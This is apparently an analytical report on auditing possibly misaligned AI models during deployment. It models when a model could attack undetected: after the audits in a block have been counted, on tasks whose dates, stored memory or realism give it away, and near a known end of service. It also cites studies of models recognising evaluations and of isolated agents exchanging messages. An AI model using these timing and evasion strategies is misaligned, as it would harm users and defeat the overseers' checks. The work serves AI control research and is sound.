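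The inspections are unannounced, but their timing is fairly predictable, as 74% come 40 to 60 weeks after the previous one. For about 20 weeks after an inspection, when inspectors may return to check that problems have been fixed, the homes' effort is above its usual level but falling. It then stays low until the next inspection becomes likely, when it rises again. Patients' survival follows the same pattern. An increase in effort of one standard deviation is associated with 5.4% lower mortality, and the researchers found no sign that the homes were admitting healthier patients at the relevant times.

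Gandhi and colleagues used a model of the homes' decisions to simulate alternatives to the current inspection schedule, none of which any state has tried. They estimate that the current threat of inspection saves 886 lives a year compared with having no inspections. Making the same number of inspections unpredictable would save 10% more lives, the same gain they would expect from 10% more inspections at the current level of predictability. An earlier version of the paper, Gandhi, Olenski and Shi (2025), put the gain from unpredictability at 12%. Perfectly regular inspections would save 12.9% fewer lives than the current schedule.

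A second study of nursing homes, *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality*, finds that nearly all of their responses to the inspection itself disappear as soon as the inspectors finish. This fits with a burst of extra staffing that Gandhi and colleagues also observed, which lasts about four days, while an average inspection lasts about five.

Restaurant inspections offer a test with much shorter notice. In Los Angeles County, several food businesses often share a building, such as a hotel or a food court, and inspectors sometimes visit more than one of them on the same day. After the first visit, the others can guess that they may be next. Makofske (2018), in *Inspection Regimes and Regulatory Compliance*, analysed 9,545 inspections of 1,913 businesses that had each been inspected both alone and on the same day as others in their building. Inspectors found 7.75% more violations, and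 16.3% more of the most serious kind, when a business was inspected alone.

Makofske compares each business with its own record, so differences between good and bad restaurants cannot explain the result. The comparison probably understates the effect of a warning, because the first business inspected on a multiple-inspection day is also taken by surprise. The result also held when he controlled for how badly the business had done at its previous inspection, which might have influenced the inspectors' plans.

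These effects are real but small beside the gap between 99 and 9,900 in the game. Nursing homes don't abandon their patients in the weeks after an inspection, and restaurants inspected without warning are only somewhat dirtier. This is partly because conduct takes time to change. In the model that Gandhi and colleagues fitted, raising or cutting effort quickly is expensive, and a home's performance at inspection depends partly on its effort in earlier weeks. It is hard to see what would similarly slow down an AI model that switched from honest work to attacks. On the other hand, the homes and restaurants are saving money and trouble, and their behaviour is no evidence that any AI model has a motive to attack. It does show that an inspected party can make use of a schedule it knows only roughly.

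### Reference periods in nuclear safeguards

Nuclear inspectors handle operations that have no natural end by choosing a period and starting again when it is over. *Unannounced Interim Inspections* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2010), a study published by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes this practice at facilities supervised by the International Atomic Energy Agency and its European counterpart, EURATOM. The reference period might be one calendar year. Inspectors make unannounced visits during the period, and the nuclear material is accounted for in detail at the end.

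Unlike the accounting, the interim visits are meant to reveal an illegal activity soon after it starts, using quick checks such as looking at seals. In the models that Avenhaus and Krieger analyse in detail, the inspector wants to shorten the time between the start of the activity and its detection, and the operator wants to lengthen it. The inspector fixes the visit dates at the beginning of the year. The operator may also decide then when to start the activity, or may wait and respond to the visits he has seen. Avenhaus and Krieger leave out the case where the inspector also plans as he goes along, because the authorities would have considerable trouble organising it.

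A defender of an AI deployment could copy the idea by dividing the work into blocks of 1,000 tasks and auditing 10 tasks chosen at random in each. She would not need to predict the length of the deployment, and the audits would not run out after the first 10,000 tasks. But a model that can see the audits can count them, and after the tenth in a block it knows that none of the remaining tasks in that block will be audited. On average, 90 tasks remain at that point. Over ten blocks, the model could make about 900 successful attacks without being caught, compared with 98 if the defender had drawn all 100 audits from the whole deployment.

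The same gap exists in nuclear safeguards after the last interim visit of the year. But inspectors can count the material at the end of the year, and anything the operator has diverted should be missing from the total. An AI deployment has no obvious equivalent of this count.

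## What a deployed model can know about its place

The models considered so far either always know where they are in a deployment or never do. A real model is more likely to come across occasional clues, such as a customer mentioning the date or a file referring to work the model did last month.

### A few revealing tasks

Suppose again that the defender audits the first n tasks and nothing afterwards. A fraction r of the later tasks contain a clue that the audits are over, and none of the audited tasks do. If the model attacks only on tasks that contain the clue, it runs no risk, and its expected number of successes is r(N − n).

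In the standard case, a model that waits for clues has a total of 9,900r. The best a blind model can do is 36, so waiting is better once r exceeds about 1 in 273. This threshold does not depend on the length of the deployment, because both totals are proportional to N − n.

The model can also combine the two plans by attacking on every revealing task and, at a low rate p, on all the others. Its expected number of successes is then

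(1 − p)^n × [r + (1 − r)p] × (N − n).

At the best p, the model attacks on 1 in n + 1 of the later tasks overall, just as it would without clues, but some of those attacks are now safe. If r is 1/(n + 1) or more, the best p is zero, and the defender never catches the model. For additive harm in the standard case, the expected numbers of successes are:

| Later tasks with a clue | Attacking only on clues | Best plan |
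|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 36 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 40 |
| 1 in 273 | 36 | 52 |
| 1 in 101 | 98 | 98 |
| 1 in 10 | 990 | 990 |

A defender who places 100 audits at random can limit any model to 98 successes, so upfront auditing is the worse choice if more than 1 in 101 of the later tasks contain a clue. Even fewer clues are enough when the harm is decisive. A model that waits for a clue beats the blind model's 94.5% chance of success once more than about 1 in 3,400 of the later tasks contain one, or about three in the whole deployment. These figures are the text's own calculations.

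### The absent-minded driver

Economists say that a player has imperfect recall if he forgets something he once knew. The best-known example comes from *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997). A man in a bar plans his drive home. He should leave the highway at the second exit, which is worth 4 to him. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0, and if he passes both exits he will spend the night in a motel, worth 1. The exits look the same, and he knows that when he reaches one he will not remember whether he has already passed the other.

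If he must choose one action for every exit, he should drive on and take the motel. He does better by randomising. If he continues with probability p at each exit, his expected payoff is

p² + 4p(1 − p),

which is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. A position-blind model is in the same situation.

When the driver reaches an exit, he learns nothing new, because he always knew he would reach one. But every trip reaches the first exit and only two thirds reach the second, so it seems reasonable for him to think there is a 60% chance that this is the first. If he now chooses a new probability of driving on, for this exit and any later one, the best choice is 1/3 instead of the 2/3 he planned. The only probability he would not want to revise in this way is 4/9, and planning to use it from the start would give an expected payoff of only about 1.19.

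### Whether to keep to the plan

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, deny any inconsistency. In their view, the driver at one exit can decide only what to do there and must take his behaviour at the other exit as given. If he expects to continue with probability 2/3 at the other exit, leaving and continuing are both worth 1.6 to him now, so he has no reason to change his plan. Piccione and Rubinstein had already considered this approach and proved that it never gives the driver a reason to depart from the best plan.

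Gilboa's *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox* goes further and argues that such problems should be set up so that no player unknowingly faces the same decision twice. In his version, the driver becomes two agents, either of whom may be called on first, and the only equilibrium in which they behave alike is the original plan.

Piccione and Rubinstein, replying to their critics in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), accept that these assumptions remove the problem but see no reason to regard them as the only correct ones. A driver who changes his mind at one exit has some reason to expect that he would do the same at the other, where he would have the same information. They also point out that Gilboa's two agents have another equilibrium, in which one leaves and the other continues. It is worth 2, more than any plan available to the driver can achieve.

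The same problem is more extreme in the audit game. A blind model that plans to attack once per 101 tasks should think, whenever it receives a task, that there is a 98% chance the audits are over. If it could choose a new rate for this task and all later ones, it would attack every time. But a model with that policy never gets past the first task. If it knew this, it would conclude that it was on task 1 and return to a rate of 1 in 101. Whatever attack rate it starts with, this reasoning leads it to choose a different one. A model that takes its behaviour on other tasks as given, as Aumann and colleagues recommend, has no reason to depart from 1 in 101.

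The defender does not have to settle this dispute. The planned rate causes the most expected harm of any single rate, so a blind model that reasons its way to a different one does less harm on average. The defender can therefore safely assume the worst case, in which the model holds to one planned rate, even if real models reason in some other way.

### Tests that a model cannot tell from real work

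Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, use imperfect recall as a tool for the defender. The defender is a principal who has one real task for an AI agent that may be misaligned. She cannot punish the agent or limit what it does, but she can first give it T simulated tasks that look exactly like the real one and erase its memory after each. The agent must therefore behave well with the same probability in the tests and in deployment.

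If the principal deploys the agent, she gains G from a good action and loses 1 from a bad one. A misaligned agent gains R from a bad action and loses 1 from a good one. Everyone gets 0 if she does not deploy it. Suppose she deploys the agent only if it behaves well in every test. The best probability of good behaviour for a misaligned agent is then

T/(T + 1) × R/(R + 1).

With R = 9, a misaligned agent passes a single test 45% of the time, ten tests 13% of the time and fifty tests 0.2% of the time. Chen and colleagues call this the screening effect. With more tests, the agent behaves better in each one but has more chances to fail, and its overall chance of passing them all always falls.

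The other effect is disciplining, in which a misaligned agent that passes the tests may still behave well in deployment because it cannot tell that the tests have ended. The principal can use this if a bad action is not too harmful. With R = 9 and G = 1, she could deploy any agent that behaves well in slightly under 90% of a large number of tests. A misaligned agent would then behave well about 90% of the time, and deploying it would be worth about 0.8 to her. When a bad action would be a catastrophe, G is tiny compared with the harm, and screening is the best she can do.

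The screening result looks much better for the defender than the audit game, in which the blind model survives the audited stage 37% of the time whether there are 100 audits or 1,000. The results differ because Chen and colleagues assume that a misaligned agent would rather not be deployed than do the real task well, whereas honest work doesn't lower the model's payoff in the audit game. As R grows, the agent's loss from honest work becomes negligible, and their formula approaches T/(T + 1), which is a bad action once in every T + 1 tasks, exactly the blind attack rate.

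Chen and colleagues show in an appendix that enough tests make a misaligned agent behave perfectly if it gets some benefit from honest work. For example, if a good action is worth a fiftieth as much to the agent as a bad one, 49 tests are enough. The basic audit game is on the boundary between these cases. I would not put much weight on any of these results without some idea of what a misaligned model would want, which nobody has yet.

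So far, the principal has committed to a testing policy in advance. Without commitment, imperfect recall still lets her screen out misaligned agents, but she gains nothing from disciplining them. If a misaligned agent behaved well enough to be worth deploying, she would deploy it whatever the tests showed, and it would then have no reason to behave well.

An agent with a perfect memory can also be unsure whether it has been deployed, if the principal draws the number of tests at random. If she can commit to this plan, it works as well as erasing the agent's memory. When every number from 0 to 99 is equally likely, a misaligned agent does best to misbehave at once, and she catches it 99% of the time. Without commitment, the tests are useless. An agent that has passed the largest possible number of tests knows that it has been deployed, so it misbehaves. The principal foresees this and will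 not deploy it at that point unless she would have trusted it without any tests.

Chen and colleagues also consider clues about whether a task is real or a test. Screening still works with enough tests if every clue that appears in deployment also appears in tests with at least some minimum probability. It can fail if some clues appear only in deployment. With R = 9, screening becomes nearly perfect only if the agent has less than a 10% chance of recognising the real task. Above that, it can be worthwhile for a misaligned agent to behave well in every test and wait for a task it recognises as real. If the agent loses nothing by working honestly, their formula gives the same threshold as the leak calculation, 1 in 101 for 100 audits.

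The same idea helps the defender in the audit game. Suppose a clue appears in 20% of later tasks. If it never appears in audited tasks, the model can expect 1,980 successes. If it also appears in 2% of audited tasks, the model should attack on only about half of the tasks with the clue, and it can expect 362 successes. As long as the clue appears in at least about 1% of audited tasks, the expected harm depends on how much more common the clue is in later tasks than in audited ones. Here the clue is ten times as common in later tasks, so the model does ten times as much harm as a blind model.

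In practice, the principal has to build convincing simulations and judge the agent's work in them correctly, which Chen and colleagues expect to be harder for valuable long-term projects. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) adds that the agent must forget whether it has acted in a simulation before. *Friend or Foe* (2025) limits the information and discretion a possibly misaligned AI receives instead of trying to detect misalignment by testing.

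### Dates

The date is an obvious clue, but models know little about it unless someone tells them. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) measured this by asking models for the current year and by checking whether they continued openings such as "In 2021 there" with a past-tense word. In models trained to follow instructions, both methods gave a year within one year of the end of the training data. The tense method also worked on 13 models without that training, with an average error of 10 months. These were small models by current standards.

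A model that isn't told the date therefore tends to answer as if its training had just ended. But when van Adrichem and colleagues put a year in the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a user's request), the models gave that year as the current one in 94.6% of cases. The year implied by their verb tenses changed to match in only 1.7% of cases. It isn't clear which of the two would guide a model planning an attack, but it seems safer for a defender to assume it would be the stated year.

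A model that knows the date may still not know its task number. Suppose a service handles 100 tasks a day, and the defender audits every task on the first day and none after that. The model finished training before the launch, so it may not know when the launch was. If the date is three months after its training data ends, it could be on the first day or the fiftieth, but if the date is two years after, it is almost certainly past the first day. Even a rough idea of the date therefore becomes more useful to the model the longer the deployment lasts. If the service runs much longer than planned, a model that at first couldn't tell where it was in the deployment may come to know that the audits are over.

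### Memory and long-running agents

A record of earlier tasks is a better clue than a date because the model can count the tasks in it. Suppose the 10,000 tasks come in sessions of 200, and the model can see all its work from the current session but none from earlier ones. From task 101 of any session, it knows that at least 100 tasks have passed, so the audits must be over. It can then attack safely on the last 100 tasks of every session, which are half of all tasks, and succeed 5,000 times.

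With sessions of 100 tasks, the model can't tell by counting tasks whether the audits have ended, because they could still be running at any point in a session. Sessions of 101 tasks allow 99 safe attacks, one at the end of each full session. A defender who relies on upfront auditing should therefore make sure that no session, and no stored memory, covers more tasks than the audited stage. This severely restricts an agent that works on one project for days or weeks, because it needs a record of its earlier work.

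Erasing each agent's memory may not be enough if agents can communicate. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged over 70,000 messages, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published by the evaluation organisation METR.

### Recognising tests

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measures how well models distinguish tests from real use, an ability known as evaluation awareness. The researchers collected 746 records of AI models at work, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. They showed these to 12 models and asked each model up to five questions about whether a record came from an evaluation. The score, AUROC, is the probability that a model rates a random evaluation record as more test-like than a random record of real use. Guessing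 gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1.

The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, and within each commercial family the newest model did best. Scores on an earlier benchmark by Needham and colleagues, which used 1,000 records from 61 sources, reached 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agents.

These scores depend on how the test is designed. Li and colleagues found that using one fixed set of questions for every model could lower a score by up to 0.08. Differences between the models that produced the records of real use also accounted for 11% of the variation in how test-like those records seemed. All the judges found records from one Claude model the most natural, so a benchmark that mixes records from different models may partly measure which model's style looks like real use.

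A model that can recognise a test when asked also may not think about it unprompted. Li and colleagues cite a finding by Apollo Research that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of runs in tests for scheming. They also cite Anthropic's report that a later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, went from mentioning evaluation in 20% of cases to 80% during training. These figures are only a lower bound on how often the models recognised a test, since a model may do so without saying so.

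Evidence from inside the models supports the same conclusion. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six open-weight models and found that a simple classifier, given only their internal activity, could separate test prompts from deployment prompts with an AUROC above 0.7. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) studied 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters and found that the ability grew steadily with size. The 2026 study also describes an outside evaluator that declined to give an assessment of a leading model's alignment because the model too often mentioned that it was being evaluated.

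These results are bad news for a defender who relies on simulated tasks, as Chen and colleagues propose. For a rough estimate, suppose the first 100 tasks are all simulations, and that a model's impressions of how real the simulated and real tasks look follow two bell curves of equal width. By the text's own calculation, a model that attacked only on the tasks that looked most real could average about 350 successful attacks with an AUROC of 0.76 and about 1,200 with an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 36 for a blind model. The bell curves are a guess, and the results depend heavily on the most realistic-looking tasks, where AUROC is a poor measure of how well a model can tell real from simulated.

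The results matter much less if the defender audits real work. Audited customer requests are as genuine as unaudited ones, so a model can't tell whether the audits are over by spotting artificial scenarios. The audit game depends on whether a model can distinguish the first 100 real tasks from the next 9,900, and none of these studies measured that.

### Deployments that come close to blindness

A developer can most easily hide a model's place in its deployment when the work is a large batch of short, similar jobs, such as labelling photographs or extracting totals from invoices. The developer can start a new session for each item and leave out the date, and the items may look much the same in the last week as in the first. Invoices have dates on them, though, so the developer would have to remove these or shuffle old and new invoices together.

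A public chatbot is a harder case because, although its sessions may be short, users mention recent events and many requests make little sense without today's date. A coding agent that works on the same project for weeks is far from blind, because the project's history records what it has already done. The same is true of an assistant that keeps notes about its user across conversations, once those notes cover more tasks than the defender audited.

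A defender who thinks her deployment is close to blind could check a random sample of later tasks for clues. She would have to check about 300 tasks and find no clues to be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 101 contain one. Looking for a date takes less work than a full audit, but the check only covers clues she can recognise, and the model may notice others.

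## Deployments that end at random

A model that can tell the audits are over may still be unable to tell how much of the deployment is left. Suppose that after each task the deployment ends with a small probability h, called the ending hazard, for reasons unrelated to attacks, such as the release of a newer model. Both sides know h, but neither gets any warning of the end.

The average deployment then lasts 1/h tasks, so a hazard of 0.0001 gives a mean of 10,000 tasks, the length used in the standard case. At that hazard, half of deployments end within about 6,930 tasks, 1% end within the first 100, and 5% last beyond 30,000. How long a deployment has already run doesn't affect how much longer it is likely to last, so one that has run for 10,000 tasks will last another 10,000 on average.

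### Hazard and discounting

The deployment reaches task i with probability (1 − h)^(i − 1). If the model would gain x₁ on the first task, x₂ on the second and so on, its expected total is

x₁ + (1 − h)x₂ + (1 − h)²x₃ + …

The same sum also describes a deployment that never ends, with a model that discounts the future by valuing each task at 1 − h times the one before. The model makes the same choices in both cases. At a hazard of 0.0001, a success 10,000 tasks from now is worth about 37% of a success today.

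Salmi (2024) points out in *Private Information about the Game Horizon* that this equivalence depends on the lack of warning. The discounting has this simple form only if the hazard is constant.

Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) reach the same equivalence in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*. Before two AI agents play a game once, they watch a simulation of themselves playing it. This would achieve little if the simulated agents had nothing to watch, because agents who had seen a simulation would know that their own choice was real and that nobody would respond to it. So the simulated agents watch a simulation too, and so do the agents inside that one. At each level there is a small chance, say 1%, that the simulation fails to run and the agents must act at once. An agent then can't tell whether its choice is the last, and the game is equivalent to an infinitely repeated one with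 ordinary discounting. If the chance of failure varies, the discounting takes a different form. Similarly, a model whose deployment becomes more likely to end as it ages would discount some stretches of its future more heavily than others.

### The best attack rate with a random ending

Consider again a position-blind model that attacks at rate p and a defender who audits the first n tasks. For additive harm, the expected number of successes is now

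(1 − p)^n × p × (1 − h)^n / h.

The hazard appears only in the last factor, which the model cannot influence, so the best rate is still 1/(n + 1). In the standard case, the expected number of successes is still 36. The same is true for any other distribution of lengths with a finite mean, provided the model learns nothing about the length during the deployment. These results and the other calculations for AI deployments below are this report's own.

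For decisive harm, the model's probability of success becomes

(1 − h)^n × (1 − p)^n × p/(p + h − hp).

If the model attacks at rate p, the chance that it attacks too early and is caught is roughly np, and the chance that the deployment ends before it attacks is roughly h/p. Their sum is smallest at p = √(h/n), or 1 in 1,000. The exact optimum is about 1 in 1,050, roughly twice the rate for a deployment of known length. At that rate, the defender catches the model in about 9% of deployments, and another 9.5% end before it attacks.

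| Mean length | Best rate, known length | Best rate, random ending | Success, known length | Success, random ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 391 | 1 in 371 | 69.7% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 1 in 2,150 | 1 in 1,050 | 94.5% | 81% |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 14,500 | about 1 in 3,200 | 99.2% | 94% |

The model does worse when the deployment ends at random because it has to allow for an early end. If it attacks slowly, the deployment might end before it attacks, but attacking faster makes an audit more likely. To hold the model's chance of success to one half, the defender needs about 1,020 upfront audits instead of the 2,270 needed when the length is known.

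Early audits also remain the best choice against a blind model. An audit planned for task 9,000 takes place in only 41% of deployments, whereas an audit on task 1 always does. An attack planned for an early task is also more likely to happen before the deployment ends, so leaving those tasks unaudited would be riskier than in a deployment of fixed length.

### What waiting costs a position-aware model

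A position-aware model that faces 100 upfront audits attacks only after they finish. At a hazard of 0.0001, there is only a 1% chance that the deployment ends first, and the model's expected number of successes is 9,900, the same as with a fixed length. At a hazard of 0.01, the average deployment lasts 100 tasks, and 63% of deployments end before the audits do. Upfront auditing therefore gives short deployments some protection even against a position-aware model, mainly because many of those deployments consist entirely of audited tasks.

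When the harm is decisive, the risk that the deployment will end before the model attacks also lets the defender do better than uniform auditing. With a known length of 10,000 tasks, 100 audits cannot reduce a position-aware model's chance of success below 99%. With a random ending, the defender can audit the first task with a probability of about 13.5% and lower that probability gradually to zero at around task 1,450, which takes about 100 audits if the deployment lasts that long. A model that attacks on the first task then succeeds 86.5% of the time. A model that waits until the audits stop does no better, because there is a 13.5% chance that the deployment will end first. Attacking on any task in between gives the same chance of success.

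A random ending therefore restores part of the case for early auditing, even against a model that can count. But the audit probabilities have to fall slowly, and the defender must draw each audit independently, because otherwise the model could use past audits to work out how many are left.

### A model with something to lose

So far the model has gained nothing from honest work. Suppose instead that it gains 1 from every task it serves, and 20 more if it attacks on that task and succeeds. If the defender catches it, it gets nothing for that task or any later one. The defender audits each task with a probability of 1%.

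Honest work on the current task gives the model a payoff of 1. An attack gives it 21 with a probability of 99%, or 20.79 on average, so the immediate advantage of attacking is 19.79. But attacking also carries a 1% chance of losing whatever the model could have gained from the rest of the deployment, so the model should attack only if the rest is worth less than 1,979.

When the deployment has a known end, that point always comes. The model works honestly for most of the deployment, then attacks every time once about 302 tasks remain. It switches well after the point at which 1,979 tasks remain because getting caught earlier would also prevent the attacks it will make at the end. On average, it succeeds about 94 times before it is caught or runs out of tasks.

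With a random end and the same mean length, the model never attacks. However long it has served, an average of 9,999 tasks remain after the current one. On any task, a 1% chance of losing them reduces its expected payoff by about 100, five times what it would gain from the attack. If the mean length falls below about 1,980 tasks, the deterrence fails and the model attacks from the start.

A model that knows when the deployment will end can expect 94 successful attacks, almost as many as the 99 it could expect if nothing deterred it and it attacked on every task from the beginning. However, the defender first gets about 9,700 tasks of honest work. Warning the model that the end is near has a similar effect. It can expect 94 successes with notice of at least 302 tasks, and about 39 with notice of 50 tasks.

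The defender could also deter the model completely in both cases, but this takes more audits when the end is known. If the end is random, auditing 1 task in 501 is enough, or about 20 audits in an average deployment. If the end is known, the probability of an audit has to rise as fewer tasks remain. When k tasks remain, including the current one, it must be at least 20/(k + 20). That is 0.2% at the beginning and 95% on the last task, and adds up to about 124 audits. Most of these audits come late in the deployment, after upfront auditing would have stopped.

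All of this depends on the model wanting to stay deployed. If it places no value on honest work, a random ending does not deter it, and it attacks from the first task, expecting 98 successes. Even if the model does value honest work, at a 1% audit rate and a mean of 10,000 tasks the defender can deter only attacks worth less to the model than about 101 tasks of that work. An attack that achieved everything a hostile model wanted would probably be worth far more, so the example is perhaps more plausible for small abuses, such as cutting corners on work the model would otherwise do properly, than for a single catastrophic act.

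### Backward induction

In the deterrence example, the known end affects only the last 302 tasks, because the model benefits from honest work whatever the defender does. A known end can do much more damage when each side behaves well only because it expects the other to respond.

The standard illustration is the prisoner's dilemma. In one version that students played in Dal Bó's (2005) *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, two players each earn 65 points if both cooperate and 35 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 100 and the other player earns 10. In a single round, a player therefore earns more by defecting, whatever the other player does.

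If the players know they will play exactly four rounds, both defect in the fourth because no later round depends on it. Both can foresee this in the third round, so nothing they do there will affect the fourth, and they defect in the third as well. The same reasoning applies to the second round and then to the first. This argument, called backward induction, in theory rules out cooperation in a game of any known length, even a million rounds.

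Suppose instead that the game continues after each round with probability 3/4, so its expected length is again four rounds. If each player responds to a defection by never cooperating again, a player who always cooperates expects 4 × 65 = 260 points, while one who defects now expects 100 + 3 × 35 = 205. Backward induction has no known last round to start from, so cooperation can be an equilibrium, although mutual defection in every round is still one.

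### How much doubt about the end is needed

Neyman (1999) proved in *Cooperation in repeated games* that players can cooperate even when their doubt about the game's length is extremely small. His players face a finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma and always know the number of rounds, T, to within a fixed margin. With a probability close to 1, they know T exactly, each knows that the other knows it, and so on through a number of steps proportional to T. The chance that T differs from its expected value is exponentially small. Cooperation is possible because T is not quite common knowledge, which would require the chain of "each knows that the other knows" to go on forever. The result shows that a cooperative equilibrium exists, but not that players would find it.

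Salmi's model helps show why private doubts matter. Two partners choose in each period whether to work or shirk. Working lowers a partner's own payoff by P and raises the other's by R, which is larger. Each partner privately knows the latest date at which she will leave, and the partnership ends when the first one leaves. If the two leaving dates are independent and have constant hazards, each partner can keep working until her own last period. A partner who will leave tomorrow still works today because her colleague probably expects to stay longer and will keep working tomorrow only if the departing partner has not shirked.

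This equilibrium exists if the partnership's chance of surviving each period is at least P/R. With a cost of 1 and a benefit of 3, the threshold is one third. The condition is the same when the partners do not know their own leaving dates, so knowing them privately does not make cooperation harder to sustain here. If both dates were public, cooperation would break down.

The simple strategy fails when the partners are likely to leave together, which in the same numerical example means a 50% or greater chance that both have the same date. Salmi's main result is that cooperation can survive even then, as long as the dates are not certain to coincide. The partners cooperate for a long time, and each begins to randomise as their own date approaches. If the hazard is low enough, their average payoff comes close to that of full cooperation. She suggests that organisations facing restructuring may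 do better to inform employees privately than publicly.

A little uncertainty about the length does not restrain an AI model the way it restrains the players in these games. They hold back near the end because they still want something from another player who has not yet given up on them. The defender in the audit game has committed to her policy beforehand, so the model's behavior depends only on how much future it expects. Suppose that in the deterrence example the length is equally likely to be any number from 9,900 to 10,100. The model would then begin to attack about 320 tasks before the expected end, slightly earlier than if it knew the length, and would still expect about 94 successes. Only substantial uncertainty helps this defender, and only if the model does not privately know its retirement date.

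The comparison might change if the defender also adapted, for instance by giving a model more freedom after a good record. The model would then have a reason to keep her expecting good behaviour, and the results on repeated games would be more relevant. But rewarding good records would also make the defender more vulnerable to a model that behaves well in order to exploit her trust later.

### Experiments with people

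Dal Bó tested the effect of a random end in an experiment with 390 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. In half of the sessions, someone rolled a four-sided die after each round to decide whether the game would continue. In the other half, the players knew the number of rounds, which Dal Bó set equal to the expected length of the random games. Matching the lengths separates the effect of an uncertain end from the effect of playing longer.

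In the games with an expected length of four rounds, 46% of players cooperated in the first round when the end was random and 35% when it was fixed. By the fourth round the figures were 35% and 11%. The last figure is close to the 10% who cooperated in games of a single round, so most players with a fixed end did treat the last round as having no future. (These results leave out the first three games of each treatment, in which the players were still learning.)

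The players also responded to details of the payoffs. When the game had an even chance of continuing after each round, mutual cooperation was an equilibrium in one version of the game but not in another. Both players cooperated in 19% of rounds in the first version and 3% in the second.

Two results fit the theory less well. More than a third of the players cooperated at the start of a game with a known last round, although backward induction predicts that nobody would. In the random games with the higher chance of continuing, most choices were still defections. The advantage of random endings may also depend on the setting. When other researchers had people play short games in almost continuous time, people cooperated more with a fixed end than with a random one.

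Economists have also created the kind of private doubt that Neyman and Salmi study. In one experiment, one player in each pair received the true number of rounds and the other received a number that was five too low. Neither knew who had the true number. Both therefore knew roughly when the game would end, but the end was not common knowledge. In theory this allows both cooperation until the second-last round and defection throughout. Many players kept cooperating past the number they had received.

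Telling players nothing about the game's length has had mixed results. Bruttel reports an experiment in which players could choose not to learn how long the game would last. Pairs without this knowledge avoided the usual drop in cooperation at the end, but their cooperation declined faster in the middle of the game. The decline was particularly fast when they did not know that the other player had also chosen not to learn the length. Hiding the end may therefore shift some bad behaviour earlier instead of preventing it.

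### Experiments with language models

Language models can use information about when a game will end, although results differ greatly between models. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran seven prisoner's dilemma tournaments between models and simple programmed strategies. They told the models that a match had a 10%, 25% or 75% chance of ending after each round, depending on the tournament. They varied these odds partly to make it harder for models to rely on remembered results from the literature. The models played differently under different odds and often mentioned the odds in their nearly 32,000 explanations of their moves.

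A model can mention the odds and still reason badly from them. In one example, a Gemini model defected because it reasoned that a 25% chance of the game ending made short-term points more important. Its opponent copied the other player's last move and occasionally forgave a defection. Against that strategy, steady cooperation would have earned more on average, even at those odds. Payne and Alloui-Cros also ran each combination of conditions only once, with small models that are now old, so the differences between tournaments are weak evidence about the effect of the odds.

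More recent models have played games with a stated last round. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 of them in a large set of games that included ten-round prisoner's dilemmas. Three models show how far apart the results were:

| | Earlier rounds | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Near-total cooperation in round 1, then a decline | 57% cooperation |
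| Gemini 3 Pro | At least 54% cooperation in every round | 0% cooperation |
| GPT-5 Nano | Under 3% cooperation in every round | Under 3% cooperation |

People typically cooperate 10% to 20% of the time in the last round of such games. Gemini 3 Pro is the most worrying of the three for a defender who relies on a clean record, because nine rounds of fairly cooperative play would not have helped her predict what it did in the tenth. But it did not follow backward induction fully, or it would have defected from the start. GPT-5 Nano played as backward induction predicts, but a player who treated each round as a separate game would have done the same.

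Affonso suggests that Claude Opus 4.6 may value cooperation for its own sake, but accepts that the study's design cannot rule out the simpler explanation that the model was not inclined to apply backward induction. Smaller models may be unable to apply it. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), the largest model, with 32 billion parameters, responded to whether a game had a fixed end, but almost always contributed its usual amount in the announced final round. The smaller models did not distinguish between games with and without a fixed end.

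Models show little sign of an end effect when they have no information about when the game will end. In a study by Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, seven models played repeated prisoner's dilemmas that always lasted 15 rounds. The prompt gave the current round number but not the total. Cooperation started at about 95% and was still about 90% in the last five rounds.

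These figures are corrected. The first version of the study described a random length of 7 to 15 rounds, with a maximum disclosed to the models, and compared their behaviour with backward induction. In fact the length was fixed and hidden from them, so that comparison made no sense. The first version also reported a fall in cooperation to about 76%, which looked like well-timed betrayal. Most of that fall came from one model, Kimi K2, which often used up its text allowance on hidden reasoning and returned an empty answer. The software recorded every empty answer as a defection, and empty answers made up 78% of Kimi K2's recorded moves.

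Even the sound results are weak evidence about whether a deployed model would attack near the end of its service. The players in these games receive a payoff table, and Payne and Alloui-Cros told theirs to maximise their total score. Defecting is then an ordinary move in a game, not evidence that the model would choose to harm its users. A deployed model gets no such table. It would have to form a goal of its own, estimate how long it was likely to remain in use, and recognise an opportunity to attack. The games are also short. Payne and Alloui-Cros limited every match to 30 rounds, and with the odds they set, most ended well before that. The model usually has the history of the game in its context, whereas a deployment may include many thousands of tasks that it cannot remember.

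The games also cannot measure how much a model values staying deployed compared with a successful attack, which is the number that matters most in the deterrence example. Points in a prompt are no substitute for it. More narrowly, the games do show that some models behave very differently in a round when told it is the last, and a defender should not assume that a model told its retirement date could not use that information.

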